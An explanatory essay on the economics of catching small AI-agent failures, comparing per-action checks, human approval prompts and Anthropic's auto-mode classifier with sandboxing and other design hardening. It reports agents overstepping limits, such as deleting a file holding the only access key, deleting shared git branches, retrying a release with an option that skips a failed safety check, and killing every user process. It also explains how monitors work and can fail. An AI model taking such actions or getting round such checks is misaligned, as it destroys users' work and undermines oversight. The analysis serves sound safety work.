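# Many small AI failures: when to check each action and when to limit the damage by design

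## Small, frequent AI failures and two ways to handle them

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions with software tools, also called tool calls, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Agents take a great many actions, and some go wrong in small ways. For example, an agent may delete something that somebody still wanted or change a setting that nobody asked it to touch. People who run agents can try to catch these failures one at a time, or they can design the system so that failures happen less often and do less damage. Both approaches have drawbacks, and the choice depends mostly on how often failures happen and how hard they are to undo.

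In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked several coding agents to tidy up a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth looked like an old leftover but held the only copy of the project's live database address and access key. A careful agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. In one version of the test, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. Three of the four agent products destroyed the file with the access key. The rubbish was gone in each case, so a test that checked only whether the task was done would have counted a success.

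The researchers built that folder as a trap, but real cases look much the same. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several from an internal log at Anthropic. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, and it can exist on a programmer's own machine, on the team's shared server, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without knowing whose it was. A third agent ran into a failed safety check while releasing software and tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6,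 a document published with the model, describes a case from internal use in which the model thought a process it had started was broken and shut down every process its user had running on the system.

Anthropic attributes such failures to overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, and to honest mistakes about how much an action would affect. Nothing in these cases suggests bad intent, which separates them from control evaluations, where researchers make an AI attempt harm to test whether safeguards hold.

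A low-severity failure is an unwanted action whose harm, taken alone, is small and repairable. Not all of the examples qualify. Losing the only copy of an access key is too serious, but a deleted branch may take five minutes to restore if a colleague still has a copy.

### Why volume matters

If the failure rate *p* is the share of actions that are failures, the expected number of failures over *N* actions is *N* × *p*. An agent with one failure per 1,000 actions would be expected to produce 10,000 failures over 10 million actions, and an agent ten times as reliable would still produce 1,000.

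The same arithmetic works for a single session. If failures are independent, the chance that a session of *n* actions contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one failure per 1,000 actions, a session of 200 actions has about an 18% chance of containing a failure, and a session of 700 actions has about an even chance. But failures may not be independent. A single shared fault, such as a wrong folder name in an instruction file that every agent reads, can cause many failures within a short time, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

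Use of AI coding agents is growing quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that coding agents are active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025. At that scale, even a very low failure rate can produce many failures. When Anthropic monitored its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, it found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which could still mean nearly 1,000 in every 10 million.

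A general value for *p* is hard to estimate because it varies so much with the situation. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three permissive products, and in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in a fourth that asks before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which product it ran in. These are shares of whole runs, and every scenario contained a temptation, so they are a poor guide to the rate per action in ordinary work.

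Lim and Neo (2026) tested agents on something closer to ordinary work in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had the agent under test continue each one while a second model played the user and simulated the tools. Across three agents and three situations, about seven in ten continuations got the lowest possible score for overstepping, and a small cluster scored higher. The misstep that each situation invited appeared in 1% to 94% of continuations, depending more on the situation than on the model.

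Public lists of incidents don't show how often AI failures happen either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 events disclosed since 2022, and usefully separates those in which someone was actually harmed from those in which researchers only showed that harm was possible. But nobody has counted the actions that took place without incident, so the registry can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

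### Catching failures and designing around them

Per-event detection means inspecting individual actions or outputs to catch the bad ones. A person or a second model can approve or block an action before it runs, or someone can review the work afterwards. Inspection doesn't have to cover every action. While Anthropic's staff were trying out Claude Opus 4.6, the company used a monitoring model to check roughly 10% of the actions Opus 4.6 took.

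Inspecting each action gets harder as tasks grow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

Design-level hardening, or passive robustness, means changing the system so that failures do less harm or happen less often, without anyone having to notice them. A sandbox enforces limits on which files and network addresses an agent can reach, so a stray delete command cannot affect anything outside it. Backups and version histories make actions reversible. A rate limit caps how many actions of one kind can happen in a given time, so a runaway loop might delete ten files instead of ten thousand. Training is also a form of hardening because it lowers *p*.

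Checks and sandboxes can both block individual actions, but a check has to tell a bad action from a good one and fails when it gets that wrong, while a sandbox applies the same rule to both. Branch protection, a setting on the shared server that refuses direct changes to a project's main branch, also applies the same rule to good and bad changes. In Karakun's *coding agent pushed deletion to main* (2026), a developer who had watched Claude push an unwanted deletion recommends it as the first safeguard to set up, because it stops the push whether it came from the developer, an agent or a forgotten script. It also stops changes the developer wants to make directly. This developer had left the branches unprotected on purpose, on personal projects where nobody else was pushing.

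Most serious deployments both check actions and limit damage by design. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 needed access outside it, so a separate agent reviewed them and rejected 7. The sandbox's limits determined which actions needed review, about 7% of the total.

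### Measuring a check

Recall and the false positive rate describe how well a check works. Recall is the share of real failures that the check catches, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the check wrongly flags.

Anthropic measured both for the automated check in Claude Code. On 52 real overeager actions it had a miss rate of 17%, and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees it had a false positive rate of 0.4%. Suppose that a check with those two rates looked at every one of the 10 million actions in the earlier example:

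| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8,300 | 1,700 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable actions | 39,960 | 9,950,040 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 48,260 | 9,951,740 | 10,000,000 |

The check catches most failures, but only about one flag in six points to a real one. Acceptable actions outnumber failures by 999 to 1, so even a tiny false positive rate produces more false flags than true ones. If failures became ten times rarer and the check stayed equally accurate, only about one flag in fifty would be right. The choice of approach therefore depends heavily on *p*. Below the break-even failure rate, checking every action costs more than it saves.

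The figure of 1,700 misses is a rough estimate. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, and its standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, or roughly 900 to 3,000 misses in the table. Anthropic collected those cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, and judged them dangerous. Milder failures may be harder to spot, because an unnecessary edit to a settings file looks a lot like a necessary one.

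### Severity, total harm and undoing

Severity is the harm one failure does. Total harm is the number of failures (*N* × *p*) multiplied by the average harm per failure (*h*). If each of the 10,000 failures takes six minutes to fix, they take 1,000 hours of work in total. A single accident that takes five people two weeks each to deal with comes to about 400 hours. People would hold a meeting and write a review about the accident, but probably not about the six-minute repairs.

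Several groups have rated the severity of AI failures on a scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action within the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, use five levels, from trivial matters of style to immediate, irreversible harm. They confirmed 547 failures among problem reports that users had filed about coding tools, and rated 326 of them in the top two levels. Few people report a needless edit that they reversed in ten seconds, so such reports heavily overrepresent severe failures and don't show that most failures are severe.

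Averages also mislead because they cannot distinguish rare, severe behaviour from frequent, mild behaviour, as the Claude Opus 4.6 system card notes about its own test scores. Multiplying by an average is reasonable in a low-stakes setting, where no small group of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over time counts. In other settings, the spread around the average matters too.

Severity also depends on response time, the time between the start of a failure and its correction. One agent in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection set up a far larger cloud database than a small development project needed, at $375 a month, along with duplicates of services that already existed. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, when about $30 would have been normal. Spread evenly, that is about $90 a week, so a developer who checked the bill after the first week would have had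 a low-severity failure to fix.

Handling AI failures after they happen only works when somebody can still fix them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent concerned already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A private file with a saved copy can meet all three. An email to a customer fails the last one, however quickly the sender deletes it. For some actions, a refund or a correction can make up for most of the harm without restoring the old state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible when a remedy exists but is prohibitively expensive.

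A single command can destroy some work and leave other work intact. In Mergify's *the day my ai agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, a developer answered "Yeah go ahead" to a proposed clean-up, expecting at most a list of old working folders. The agent deleted every folder, using an option that overrides git's refusal to discard unsaved work. The branches survived because git had a record of them, but the uncommitted work was lost.

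Luck can also determine whether a failure causes lasting damage. In November 2026, Claude was asked to renumber pages and deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the files were recovered only because the storage service Dropbox kept a version history that the agent could not reach.

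Reversible failures can still cause harm. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery from saved copies and found that restoring a whole file can erase edits that a colleague made after the agent's mistake. But people have time to find and repair a reversible failure. Reviewing an irreversible one afterward can only establish what happened, so any protection has to be in place before the action runs.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Claude's classifications. If failures were spread evenly across all actions, about 80 of the 10,000 failures in the running example would be irreversible. There is no particular reason to expect an even spread, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

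## When checking every action is worth the cost

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who wrote about quality management, argued in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) that a factory's cheapest policy is often to inspect either every part its suppliers deliver or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule. Let *p* be the share of parts that are defective, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂ the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product because of one bad part. Inspection costs *k*₁ per part, and skipping it costs an average of *p* × *k*₂ per part. The factory has to replace a bad part under either policy, so the cost of the replacement doesn't affect the choice. Inspecting everything is therefore cheaper when *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, and inspecting nothing is cheaper when *p* is smaller.

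In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each integrated circuit it bought, and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30. Testing would have broken even if 1% of the circuits were bad (0.30/30). Only 0.015% were, so each $0.30 test saved an average of less than half a cent in repairs. With 60 circuits in each television, the company wasted nearly $18 per set.

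Deming's other example is a department store where work passed from one area to another. Checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500 on average, so the break-even rate was 1 mistake in 2,000 transactions. The actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so the store did better to check every transaction.

Even under "inspect nothing," the factory still has to inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable, meaning that the defect rate varies only by chance. The rule compares costs at an average *p*, and last month's average is a poor guide if the process has since changed.

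### Where the rule holds

The rule applies to one kind of part at a time and assumes that spares are available. It also assumes that the factory tests every finished product before shipping it, and that a product fails that test exactly when the part is bad. These last two assumptions are the hardest to carry over to AI agents. In Deming's factory the final test catches every defect, so skipping inspection only means paying for the repair later. An agent's work may have no final test. A needless change to a setting can go unnoticed for months while its cost grows, as happened with the oversized cloud database.

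Even in manufacturing, that later cost is hard to estimate. Michel Baudin's *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) accepts Deming's formula but points out that the cost of letting a defect through is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

It makes sense to inspect either every part or none because inspecting half gives half the benefit at half the cost, and if that is worth doing, so is inspecting the other half. Partial inspection also does little against rare defects. Baudin gives the example of a supplier that has delivered 3 bad parts in a million. Without inspection, a new batch of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of containing no bad parts. Inspecting 510 of them raises that to only 99.8%.

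In the 1980s and 1990s, statisticians found that this reasoning covers many more situations than Deming's, including ones where inspectors make mistakes, as long as those mistakes are independent. But it requires that items be independent and equally likely to be bad, and that the total cost be the sum of the costs of each item. If either condition fails, inspecting only some of the items can be the cheapest policy.

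Independence fails when the result of one inspection is evidence about the next item. That happens whenever *p* is unknown. Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, treated this case with a plan in which the inspector uses the results so far to decide whether to continue. A run of good items suggests a low *p* and is a reason to stop. Common-cause failures have a similar effect. When many agents share one faulty instruction file, checking a few actions from each group of agents could catch the problem early.

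Losses can't simply be added up when one error spoils the work that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should confirm the steps of a long agent task, counting only the time lost. A simple version shows why checking some steps can be better than checking all or none. Suppose a user confirms after every *k* steps and must redo every step from an error up to the next confirmation. Confirming takes time *a*, redoing one step takes time *t*, and each step has a probability *p* of error. If errors are rare, the time lost per step is roughly *a*/*k* + *pt*(*k* + 1)/2, which is lowest when *k* is about √(2*a*/(*pt*)). If confirming and redoing a step each take 30 seconds and 2% of steps contain an error, the best interval is about ten steps.

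### Allowing for an imperfect check

Deming assumes that an inspector never misses a bad part or rejects a good one. Operations researchers had dropped that assumption by 1968, when *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* gave a decision rule that depends on both the chance of detecting a failure and the penalty costs. A rule for agents also has to account for false alarms. Let *L* be the average loss from one failure, *r* the recall of the check, *f* its false positive rate, *F* the cost of one false alarm and *c* the cost of running the check once.

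Without a check, the expected loss per action is *pL*. With one, there are three costs per action:

- running the check, *c*
- the failures it misses, *p*(1 − *r*)*L*
- the false alarms it raises, (1 − *p*)*fF*

The check pays when those three add up to less than *pL*, which is the same as

*prL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

Moving every term with *p* to the left gives the break-even rate:

*p* > (*c* + *fF*) / (*rL* + *fF*)

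A perfect check has *r* = 1 and *f* = 0, so the right-hand side becomes *c*/*L*, which is Deming's rule again. The formula assumes that a caught failure costs nothing more. If somebody has to spend time handling it, *L* should be the loss avoided minus the cost of that time.

To see how this works, take the recall and false positive rate that Anthropic measured for the automated check in Claude Code, 0.83 and 0.004, and assume everything else. One action in 1,000 fails, so *p* = 0.001. Each failure costs $5, about six minutes of work at $50 an hour. A false alarm costs $0.25, because the agent has to find another way to do something harmless, and each check costs $0.002. The break-even rate is then

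(0.002 + 0.004 × 0.25) / (0.83 × 5 + 0.004 × 0.25) = 0.003 / 4.151 ≈ 0.00072

or about one failure in 1,400 actions. The assumed failure rate is slightly higher, so checking pays, but not by much. The check prevents $0.00415 of loss per action and costs $0.0030, a net gain of about $0.00115. Over 10 million actions that comes to about $11,500.

Having a person check every action is much harder to justify. If a glance at each action costs $0.50 of someone's time and is never wrong, the break-even rate is 0.50/5, or 10%. *The Checking Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI tools in regulated firms. A tool pays for itself even if people review everything when checking an output costs much less than producing it, as when the tool copies fields out of documents. It doesn't pay for itself in work that depends heavily on judgement, because checking costs nearly as much as deciding.

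Exact checks written in ordinary code can have a much lower break-even rate. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studied checks on shell commands and code edits that run before the action and take microseconds to milliseconds. Some raised no false alarms, and the errors came from a softer group of checks with limited coverage. When *f* = 0 and *c* is tiny, a check is worth running at almost any failure rate, even if it catches only a small share of failures.

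Code can't settle every question, though. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) uses the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check whether a disclosure was on time by comparing two dates, so paying for a model call to do it is a waste. But deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, and a program that only looks for the word "conflict" would approve disclosures that nobody had assessed.

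The break-even rate also depends on the number of rules. If a model checks each action against ten rules in ten separate calls, each with the cost and false positive rate from the example, then *c* rises to $0.02 and about 3.9% of acceptable actions set off at least one false alarm. If recall stays the same, the break-even rate rises tenfold, to about 0.7%.

*HALLMARK* (2026), which tested tools that look for faulty citations, concludes that checking with a language model is worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where people later filter out the false alarms. Language model checks cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based ones. Running the model as an agent that can use tools multiplied the cost by a further two to five, without a matching gain in accuracy. One rule-based tool achieved a comparable balance of catches and false alarms without calling a model.

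The same reasoning applies to making an existing check more sensitive. If the new setting adds Δ*r* to recall and Δ*f* to the false positive rate, the change pays when

*L*/*F* > (1 − *p*)Δ*f* / (*p*Δ*r*)

Suppose raising recall from 83% to 93% would double the false positive rate to 0.8%. At one failure per 1,000 actions, the change would be worthwhile only if a failure cost more than about 40 times as much as a false alarm. In the example it costs 20 times as much, so the less sensitive setting is better.

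*The More the Better?* (2026) shows how strongly this depends on *p*. In its tests, a team of AI agents caught more defects in financial memos than a single agent did, but also raised more false alarms. At the share of defects in those memos, the team was worth using over the single agent once a missed defect was 0.4 to 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% to 5% of entries had been defective, that ratio would have had to be roughly 10 to 60 times higher. The paper also compared the team with simpler ways of combining three runs, assuming that 2% of entries were defective. A majority vote was best while a miss was less harmful than about 15 to 55 false alarms, depending on the model. Above that threshold, accepting anything flagged by any run was best. The team was never the best choice, although the method of counting false alarms probably made it look worse than it was. These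 calculations were exploratory.

### Whether a finding is worth a person's time

The break-even formula decides whether to run a check. A check that reports to people also has to decide which of its findings to show them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI made this choice for the AI reviewer that comments on proposed code changes. A finding is worth showing when this quantity is positive:

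*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(human verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

*C*(saved) is what the person gains if the finding is right. *C*(human verification) is the cost of working out whether it is right, which the person pays either way, and *C*(false alarm) is the further damage if it is wrong. Rearranging gives the lowest probability of being correct at which a finding is worth showing:

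(*C*(human verification) + *C*(false alarm)) / (*C*(saved) + *C*(false alarm))

Suppose a correct flag saves $5, looking at a flag costs $0.50, and a wrong flag does another $0.25 of damage. A flag is then worth showing only if it has at least a 0.75/5.25, or one in seven, chance of being correct. In the earlier example, about one flag in six was real, so an average flag would just be worth showing. If failures were ten times rarer, one flag in fifty would be real, and showing them would waste people's time.

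Some findings aren't worth showing even when they are certainly right. If fixing a typo in a private notebook saves $0.10 and reading the comment costs $0.50, the comment costs more than it saves. Trębacz and colleagues give much the same example.

They also accepted somewhat lower recall to get fewer false alarms, because people stop using a slow or noisy tool. The formula leaves this effect out because it treats each finding separately. If ten poor comments lead a developer to turn the reviewer off, the harm from the tenth includes missing every real bug the reviewer would have caught afterwards. OpenAI made the opposite choice for the checks it uses during training, where an oversensitive check doesn't interrupt anyone.

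### Adding hardening to the calculation

When defect rates are very low, Baudin recommends building simple gauges and mistake-proofing devices into the production line rather than inspecting samples of incoming parts. The equivalent for AI agents is design-level hardening, which costs a lot to set up but little or nothing per action, whereas a check costs something every time it runs.

Let *H* be the one-off cost, *h* the share of expected loss that the hardening removes, and *d* the average cost per action of the friction it causes, such as a sandbox blocking a harmless download. Over *N* actions, hardening pays when

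*N*(*phL* − *d*) > *H*

If *phL* is smaller than *d*, hardening is never worthwhile, regardless of the number of actions. Otherwise it becomes worthwhile once *N* is large enough. *N* should count only the actions taken before the hardening has to be redone, so hardening that breaks with every software update may never be worthwhile.

If hardening in the same example costs $20,000 to build, removes 90% of the loss and adds $0.0005 of friction per action, it saves 0.001 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.0005 = $0.004 per action and recovers its cost after 5 million actions. Checking saves only $0.00115 per action but has no set-up cost here, so hardening saves more overall only after 20,000 / (0.004 − 0.00115), or about 7 million actions.

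These are the costs over 10 million actions:

| | Set-up | Checks and friction | False alarms | Remaining failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Checking | $0 | $20,000 | $9,990 | $8,500 | $38,490 |
| Hardening | $20,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Both | $20,000 | $25,000 | $9,990 | $850 | $55,840 |

Hardening the system and checking every action costs more than doing neither. Once hardening has removed 90% of the loss, only $0.0005 per action remains. The check would prevent 83% of that, about $0.0004, but its false alarms alone cost more than twice as much. Even a check that was free to run would lose money at the same false positive rate. An exact check with no false alarms would still save money if it had the same recall and cost less than $0.0004 per action to run.

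The result changes with fewer actions. Over 1 million actions, checking saves about $1,150, while hardening loses $16,000. A small team would do better with a check, or with hardening that someone else has already paid for, such as a sandbox that comes with the agent.

### When the failure rate or the loss is uncertain

The example gives exact values for quantities that people rarely know well, and its conclusion about checking is easily reversed. Checking would lose money if the failure rate were 28% lower, if a failure cost $3.60 instead of $5, if false alarms cost $0.55 each, or if the false positive rate were 0.9%. The table below varies only the failure rate and shows the net saving over 10 million actions compared with doing nothing.

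| Failure rate | Checking | Hardening | Both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −$25,800 | −$20,500 | −$50,100 | Neither |
| 0.0005 | −$9,200 | −$2,500 | −$30,400 | Neither |
| 0.001 | $11,500 | $20,000 | −$5,800 | Hardening |
| 0.005 | $177,600 | $200,000 | $190,800 | Hardening |
| 0.01 | $385,100 | $425,000 | $436,600 | Both |

At 10 million actions, checking alone is not the best choice at any failure rate. Choosing the wrong option costs much more at the high failure rates in the table than at the low ones. Hardening the system when the true rate is 0.0001 loses about $20,000, while doing nothing when it is 0.01 loses more than $400,000.

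When *p* is uncertain, the formula should use its mean, because the saving from checking rises linearly with *p*. The mean can be very different from the most likely value. Suppose there is an 80% chance that *p* is 0.0003 and a 20% chance that it is 0.004. The most likely value is well below the break-even rate of 0.00072, but the mean is 0.00104, so checking everything is better than checking nothing.

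Finding out which value of *p* is right would be better still. Checking only if *p* turned out to be 0.004 would save an average of about $14,000 more over 10 million actions than checking regardless, so that is the most it is worth spending to estimate *p*, for example by reviewing a sample of finished work. This also supports Deming's advice to keep inspecting a little even when inspection doesn't pay. Similarly, *Inspection, Learning and Process Quality Improvement Activity* argues that, under a certain condition, factory managers should inspect and improve the process together even when inspection alone looks uneconomic.

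The mean also works for *L* if *L* and *p* are unrelated, but often they are related. Suppose half of an agent's actions fail at a rate of 0.0002 and cost $1 per failure, and the other half fail at 0.0018 and cost $9. The averages are still 0.001 and $5, but the expected loss is $0.0082 per action instead of $0.005. It would be best to check only the riskier half. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) has a cost model that allows for this. It adds up the cost of the decisions an agent makes alone, the higher cost of those it passes to a person, and a penalty for each error nobody reviewed. If the person is always right, the cheapest policy is to pass a decision to them when the chance of error times the penalty exceeds the extra cost of asking. This policy applies Deming's rule separately to each kind of situation.

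If nobody can say how large a loss might be, a few extreme cases dominate the average loss, so the average is a poor basis for deciding whether to check. *When Should Users Check?* suggests requiring confirmation for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

A check can also be too weak for the stakes. The break-even formula favors checking more as *L* grows because it assumes that every action the check approves goes ahead. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds the option of not acting. In its model, an agent must decide whether to act on a stored memory that may be false. If the possible loss is small, the agent should act even after a bad result from the check, and if the loss is very large, it should hold off even after a good result. The check is pointless in both cases. If the memory has a 5% chance of being false, the check is right 90% of the time and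 holding off costs $2, a single check can be useful only if the loss from acting on a false memory is between about $6 and $344. The cost of the check narrows that range further. Above the range, the agent needs a better check or should not act.

Recall is uncertain as well. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* distinguishes factory inspectors whose error rates are known and constant from those whose performance is erratic. The break-even formula assumes the first kind. An AI checker may be worst at catching the failures that an AI agent is most likely to produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when the checker and the agent share weaknesses, their errors become correlated, so oversight can get worse while the measured figures look stable. OpenAI's code reviewer and code-writing agent use the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues found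 that the reviewer caught a larger share of known bugs in code written by people than in code written by the agent. In the worked example, checking is no longer worth the cost if recall falls below 60%.

Rough estimates can be enough to improve how checks are chosen. In *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, Chevalier and Wein worked out where to test circuit boards at Hewlett-Packard and how strict each test should be. They couldn't estimate the inputs well enough to find the best policy, but an approximate policy appeared to do better than the plant's past practice.

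## Checking actions before they run

The simplest way to check an agent's actions is to have a person approve them. In manual mode, a coding agent shows each command before running it and waits for someone to allow or refuse it. Refusing a command prevents the harm it would have caused, so the check works even for actions that can't be undone, as long as the person reads the command before deciding.

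Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one action in 1,000 is bad, a perfectly attentive reviewer still approves 99.9% of them. But when Claude presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans are easier to judge, because they are in ordinary language and concern what the user wants, and many of the rejections are probably requests for changes. Even so, the gap suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands.

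After many harmless permission prompts, people stop paying attention to them, which is usually called approval fatigue. Some turn the prompts off. As of June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Reading the approval prompt may not help much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 the prompt gave too little information, because it showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves everything in the script.

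### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

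The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused. Adding the testers' refusals would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation, though people who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been the least careful to begin with.

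With over a thousand testers, the 95% interval for the 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain the result. It is less clear how well the result carries over to people working on their own code. The testers had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment, and they didn't know the project well enough to notice that a folder mattered. Both would make them less careful than a developer at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, the planted command was clearly dangerous, and they hadn't seen months of harmless prompts on that project, all of which would make them more likely to catch the command. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the study compares only how often people approve dangerous ones.

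The testers may not have been unusual. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. For single types of action, it ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The developers volunteered and described their own habits, so the survey can't show how many bad commands they approved.

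Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. How closely people looked at a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how rushed they were. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) adds evidence of habituation in real projects, from the related task of reviewing code that agents have finished. Across 11,429 such reviews by 400 people, the approval rate for agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects.

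People can do much better than 13.6%. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond what the user had asked for and allowed 94.1% of the ones the task required. But they saw only 18 prompts, each of which explained in plain language what would happen, and 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the request, so they had good reason to stay alert.

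Even then, performance depended heavily on the action. About 88% of these participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants seem to have judged whether an action was harmful or unwelcome rather than whether they had authorised it. That is a sensible way to avoid disasters, but it lets minor failures through.

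Yan also had a third group decide in advance, by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them during the day. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action.

### What a prompt costs

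The earlier break-even rate of 10% for a person who checks every action assumed that the person was never wrong. Keep the same costs, $5 per failure and $0.50 per check, which is 18 seconds at $100 an hour. If the person catches only 13.6% of failures and false alarms cost nothing, the break-even rate is

0.50 / (0.136 × 5) ≈ 0.74

Asking would be worth the time only if at least about three in four actions were dangerous. If time were valued at $50 an hour, the threshold would still be more than one in three. At the 5% recall of a long session, asking would never be worth the time, because each prompt would prevent only $0.25 of loss even if every action were dangerous.

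Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed and accuracy, the break-even rate falls sharply to about 8%, assuming each false alarm costs $0.25. This is still 80 times the assumed failure rate of one in 1,000.

Prompts make more sense when a failure would be expensive. At one failure per 1,000 actions and 13.6% recall, an 18-second prompt pays for itself once the average failure costs more than about $3,700. A damaged live database might cost that much, unlike a deleted scratch file.

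Asking less often may also make each prompt more effective, since the testers caught the most at the start of their sessions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests arrive. In the model, sending more actions for review can make the system less safe, and the safest policy is to send only some of them. The reviewers were simulated, but the result fits what happened to the testers.

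### How the two-stage classifier works

Auto mode hands the approval decision to a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier because it sorts actions into "allow" and "block". Some low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. For the rest, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one awaiting a decision, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools.

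Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from talking it into a bad decision, for example by claiming to own a branch it is trying to delete. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic also tried a version without the user's messages, which missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

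The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of stored files or changes to jobs that the agent didn't start, along with a few exceptions. The classifier must judge a command by what it would really do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must consider the script's contents. It must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" is not permission to delete a whole batch of them.

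The decision has two stages. First, the model gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers "allow", the action runs. If it answers "block", the same model rereads the material and reasons in writing before making a final decision. The second stage adds fairly little computation because the system can reuse most of the processing from the first stage, and only a small share of actions are flagged for it.

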